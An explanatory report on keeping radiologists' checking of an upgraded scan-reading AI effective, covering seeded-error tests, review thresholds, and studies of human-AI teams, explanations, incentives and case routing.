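The hospital uses the upper confidence limit because a measured miss rate of 55% could easily mean a true rate of 65%. If people miss a share m of n seeded errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about:

Upper limit = m + 1.96·√(m(1 − m)/n)

Suppose the hospital seeds 93 errors after the upgrade and the radiologists miss 34 of them. The miss rate is 37% and its upper limit is 46%, so the hospital skips the review. The radiologists are probably checking a little less, but the upgrade still appears to have cut uncaught mistakes from 3.0% of cases to about 1.8%. The hospital would still skip the review if they missed 46 errors, which would put the upper limit at 59.6%, but would have to hold one if they missed 47, which would put it at 60.7%.

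The table shows how often a test of this size would lead to a review. Before the upgrade, 3.0% of cases had an uncaught mistake.

| True new miss rate | Cases with an uncaught mistake | Chance of a review |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | Less than 0.1% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 97% |
| 70% | 3.5% | More than 99.9% |

The rule therefore rarely fails to trigger a review after a harmful loss of vigilance, but it often triggers an unnecessary one when the miss rate is around 50%. That is a reasonable trade if a review takes a few weeks of someone's time and an uncaught mistake can kill a patient. A smaller test would lead to more unnecessary reviews. With only 24 seeded errors, the hospital would order one about 15% of the time even if its radiologists checked as well as before.

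The role-change condition covers cases where the 60% limit is wrong. If the hospital lets the tool discharge patients and this doubles the average harm per mistake, the break-even miss rate falls to 30%. The upgrade then brings no benefit, even if radiologists check as carefully as before. Doubling the number of scans also doubles the total number of uncaught mistakes, so the hospital should count a large increase in volume as a role change. It should also count a new group of patients, a new connection to other software, and the loss of a second reader.

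Scheduled tests catch slow changes. Suppose the miss rate is 30% just after the upgrade and rises by two percentage points a month, reaching 60% after 15 months. If the hospital seeds 93 errors every three months, it has about an 87% chance of ordering a review within a year, before the benefit is gone. More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If the miss rate stayed at 40%, four tests a year would have about a 10% chance of triggering at least one unnecessary review.

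The rule could fail if the figures behind the 60% limit are wrong. The vendor may have measured the 5% error rate on easier scans. If the tool is wrong on 7% of this hospital's scans, the break-even miss rate is only 43%, and the hospital should have held a review when its radiologists missed 34 of the 93 errors. The old miss rate may also be wrong. If the hospital estimated it from 28 misses in 93 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 42% to 79%. To allow for this uncertainty, the hospital could skip the review only if it is confident that the new miss rate is less than twice the old one. With 28 misses before the upgrade, it could then accept at most 36 afterwards, instead of 46.

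The rule also doesn't count wrongful overrides. Suppose radiologists miss 40% of the new version's mistakes but become suspicious of it and overturn 4% of its correct readings instead of 2%. The team error rate rises from 4.8% to 5.8%, yet the hospital would almost certainly skip the review. In the opposite case, described earlier, they miss 70% of the mistakes but overturn so few correct readings that total errors fall, and the hospital would hold a review anyway. That review may still be worthwhile if missing a bleed is much worse than reporting one that isn't there. If both kinds of error do similar harm, the hospital should set its limit on the team error rate instead, which also requires measuring how often radiologists overturn correct readings.

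## Restoring the human check or replacing it

Reviewers who find too many mistakes getting through have to ask whether the human check still does more good than harm. Suppose the upgraded scan reader is wrong on 50 scans in 1,000. If radiologists catch 30% of its mistakes and overturn 2% of its correct readings, they prevent 15 errors and add 19. The hospital would have fewer wrong reports if nobody checked the tool. It might still keep the check if the 15 were missed bleeds and the 19 were false alarms. Otherwise, it has to improve the check, change which cases people see, or replace the check with something else.

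### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to slightly overstate true performance.

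The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
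| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, an upgrade could turn a useful human check into a harmful one, even if people check just as carefully, because the AI has become better at the task than they are.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, or 0.20 worse without the outliers.

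In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore evidence against that arrangement, and other ways of involving people may work better. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

### Making people think first

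One way to restore checking is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three methods worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

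| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Having people think before seeing the AI's suggestion more than tripled the share of its mistakes that they corrected, but hardly changed their overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, these people were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They apparently rejected more good advice, although the experimenters did not test that difference.

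This makes the method less attractive after an upgrade. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, thinking first would have lowered their overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. The method suits tools that make mistakes often, or whose mistakes do much more harm than overriding a correct answer.

Participants also found the system more complex, and the method helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A radiologist who has to read every scan before seeing the tool's answer also saves little time with it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the method only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

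### Explanations and evidence

Explanations, which seem like a gentler remedy, can make people accept an answer without helping them judge it. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. Across five other studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this in terms of costs and benefits, and notes that most such research has used multiple-choice questions.

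A scan reader can quickly check an arrow pointing to a suspected bleed, while three paragraphs of reasoning may take longer to check than the scan. But an arrow can't help the reader find a bleed the tool has missed.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations, but in 2026 they found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. The later result doesn't show that explanations improved anyone's judgement, because if the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise their score.

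Making the evidence easy to reach may help more. Warren and colleagues showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, with two source documents that they could open with one click on the same screen. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. 83% did so without an explanation, compared with 55% or 57% with one, depending on the type.

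Participants still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts and rejected 27% of the right ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much that access reduced overreliance. It still supports the earlier suggestion of showing the scan beside the tool's reading, and perhaps hiding any written explanation until the radiologist has looked at the scan.

### Paying for caught errors

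Paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) offered some radiologists a bonus for accurate readings and found no significant effect. Such bonuses also become more expensive as the tool improves, reaching about $143 per correct report in the earlier example.

Paying for caught seeded errors avoids this problem, at least in theory. Suppose again that checking a scan costs a radiologist $1 of effort and catches 70% of mistakes. If the hospital seeds errors into 3% of scans, she gains from checking if she earns more than about $48 for each seeded error she catches. She will catch one in about every 48 scans, so the bonus costs the hospital only about $1 per scan, however accurate the tool becomes. In Wharton's discussion, Cachon argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier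 will improve results. It would also reduce the bonus needed, by half if checking took only 50 cents of effort.

The hospital would also have to penalize false alarms. Otherwise, a radiologist could earn about $1.43 per scan by rejecting every reading without looking. Deducting $1.50 for each correct reading she rejects would remove that incentive. But individual bonuses require individual records, which staff may resist. The accuracy bonus in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also suggests that people may not respond to money as the theory predicts.

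Routine seeding may help even without a bonus, though the rising catch rate at the European airport is only weak evidence of that. At a 3% seeding rate, radiologists would have 30 extra readings to correct per 1,000 scans.

### Sending each case to a person or the AI

The hospital could also stop asking a person to check every output. The strongest case for this comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

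The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their own estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions and they took 4% longer. On average, they became no more accurate. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4%.

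Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow raises the chance to 30%. The radiologist notices the shadow, and the AI also gives a 30% chance. If the AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, the chance is still 30%. A radiologist who treated the two estimates as independent evidence would put it at 62%.

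Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the researchers' calculations favour sending most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The experiment used an AI model from 2019, so it might make sense to give a current tool a larger share of the cases.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar division of work in their fact-checking experiment, in which GPT-4o estimated the chance that a statement was true. The table shows the accuracy they either measured in the first group of 1,501 people or predicted from that group's data.

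| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 75.1% |

When the researchers tried their designs on new participants, accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction each time. People added something when the AI was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true. But showing them the AI's estimate in such cases added almost nothing.

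Upgrading the AI changes the best way to divide work between it and people. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. A hospital that divides its scans this way should recalculate the division for each new version of the AI.

The division works only if the AI's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, published in May 2026, tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best way of dividing the questions raised this to only 69.3%. On 8.9% of questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect division could have reached about 78%. The AI's confidence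 was little help in finding those questions, because it was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

They also tried splitting each question into parts and giving people the parts where the AI had low confidence. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 points for long texts but lowered it by 42 points for graduate-level science. It did not change accuracy on deception, probably because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation, and none of the parts covered whether someone was being deceptive. The participants were not experts, so specialists might add more, and the study was much too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points.

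### Judging separately and breaking ties

*Beyond AI advice* proposes that a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers tested this method on ten datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos, by combining answers that 1,229 people had already given. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

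People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it 34% of the time, while the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but when the AI was wrong, the procedure was right 12 percentage points less often than people with advice. A hospital that worries more about following the AI's mistakes than about overriding correct advice might therefore prefer a different method.

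A major advantage of the procedure during an upgrade is that the tool's reputation can't make people check less. Suppose each radiologist is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the tool and colleagues. A tool's mistake is corrected only if both radiologists are right, so the miss rate is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. A correct reading is overturned only if both are wrong, so the wrongful override rate is 0.2², or 4%. If the tool's error rate then falls from 10% to 5%, the team error rate falls from 7.2% to 5.6%.

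But the tool alone would now be wrong only 5% of the time, and with these radiologists the procedure beats it only if the tool is wrong on more than about 5.9% of scans. With radiologists who are right 90% of the time, that threshold falls to about 1.2%. If people and the tool tend to misread the same scans, the procedure will catch fewer mistakes than this calculation suggests.

The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. When that person was a weak performer, the procedure did worse than showing people the AI's advice. So a hospital could give the job to its most experienced radiologists, who would then see only the disputed scans.

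### Choosing a weaker AI on purpose

Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made about as many right decisions with the better AI as with the weaker one. The experiment is therefore weak support for the idea it is usually cited for, that a hospital could deliberately choose a worse tool if better ones make people careless.

Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) is also often cited for this, but the AI it describes helped by increasing reliance, whereas a hospital with careless radiologists needs to reduce it. The AI exaggerated its confidence, for example by reporting 80% instead of 70%, but its answers were no less accurate. People followed it more often, and because it was usually better than they were, their accuracy rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

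Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, makes a better argument in Wharton's discussion. He says a slightly weaker AI can improve a team's results if it uses information people don't already have, because they then can't count the same evidence twice. In Krass's interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025), he recommends training "the best possible AI tool for humans". But the benefit would come from the new information, so this is no reason to prefer a tool that merely makes more mistakes.

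Double counting can be a reason to want a stronger AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who share some information with an AI and count it twice. In that model, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. The fact-checking experiment also gives a reason not to weaken the AI. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% chance, but its more precise estimates more than made up for the lost effort. Agarwal and colleagues therefore found no benefit in making the estimates less precise.

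A less accurate tool can be safer than its upgrade. In the earlier example, the upgrade halved the tool's error rate to 5%, but uncaught mistakes rose from 3.0% to 3.5% of cases, so returning to the old version would help. But if a better check cut the share of the new version's mistakes that were missed from 70% to 50%, uncaught mistakes would fall to 2.5% of cases. An automated check that missed 40% of them would lower this to 2.0%, even if no person checked the output. Returning to the old version is therefore best as a stopgap while the hospital builds and tests a better check.

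### Choosing a response

The hospital can choose between these responses once it has measured the accuracy of the tool alone, radiologists alone, and the two together. If it replaces the human check, it needs evidence that the replacement works, such as the test in which Anthropic's automated permission check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. It also needs a plan for when the tool is unavailable. The examples below assume the same upgrade, from a 10% error rate to 5%, and that 3.0% of cases had an uncaught mistake before it.

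| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the upgrade and the check | Total harm has fallen, and the check prevents more harm than it causes | Radiologists miss 40% of mistakes, so 2.0% of cases have an uncaught one, and they rarely overturn correct readings |
| Redesign the check | People can catch the mistakes but usually don't | Radiologists miss 20% in an announced test but 70% in ordinary work |
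| Automate with another check | People add more errors than they remove, and a tested replacement does better | Radiologists prevent 15 errors per 1,000 scans and add 19, while a second tool prevents 30 and adds 5 |
| Withdraw the upgrade | Total harm has risen, and no better check is ready | Radiologists miss 70% of mistakes, and the hospital has no tested replacement |
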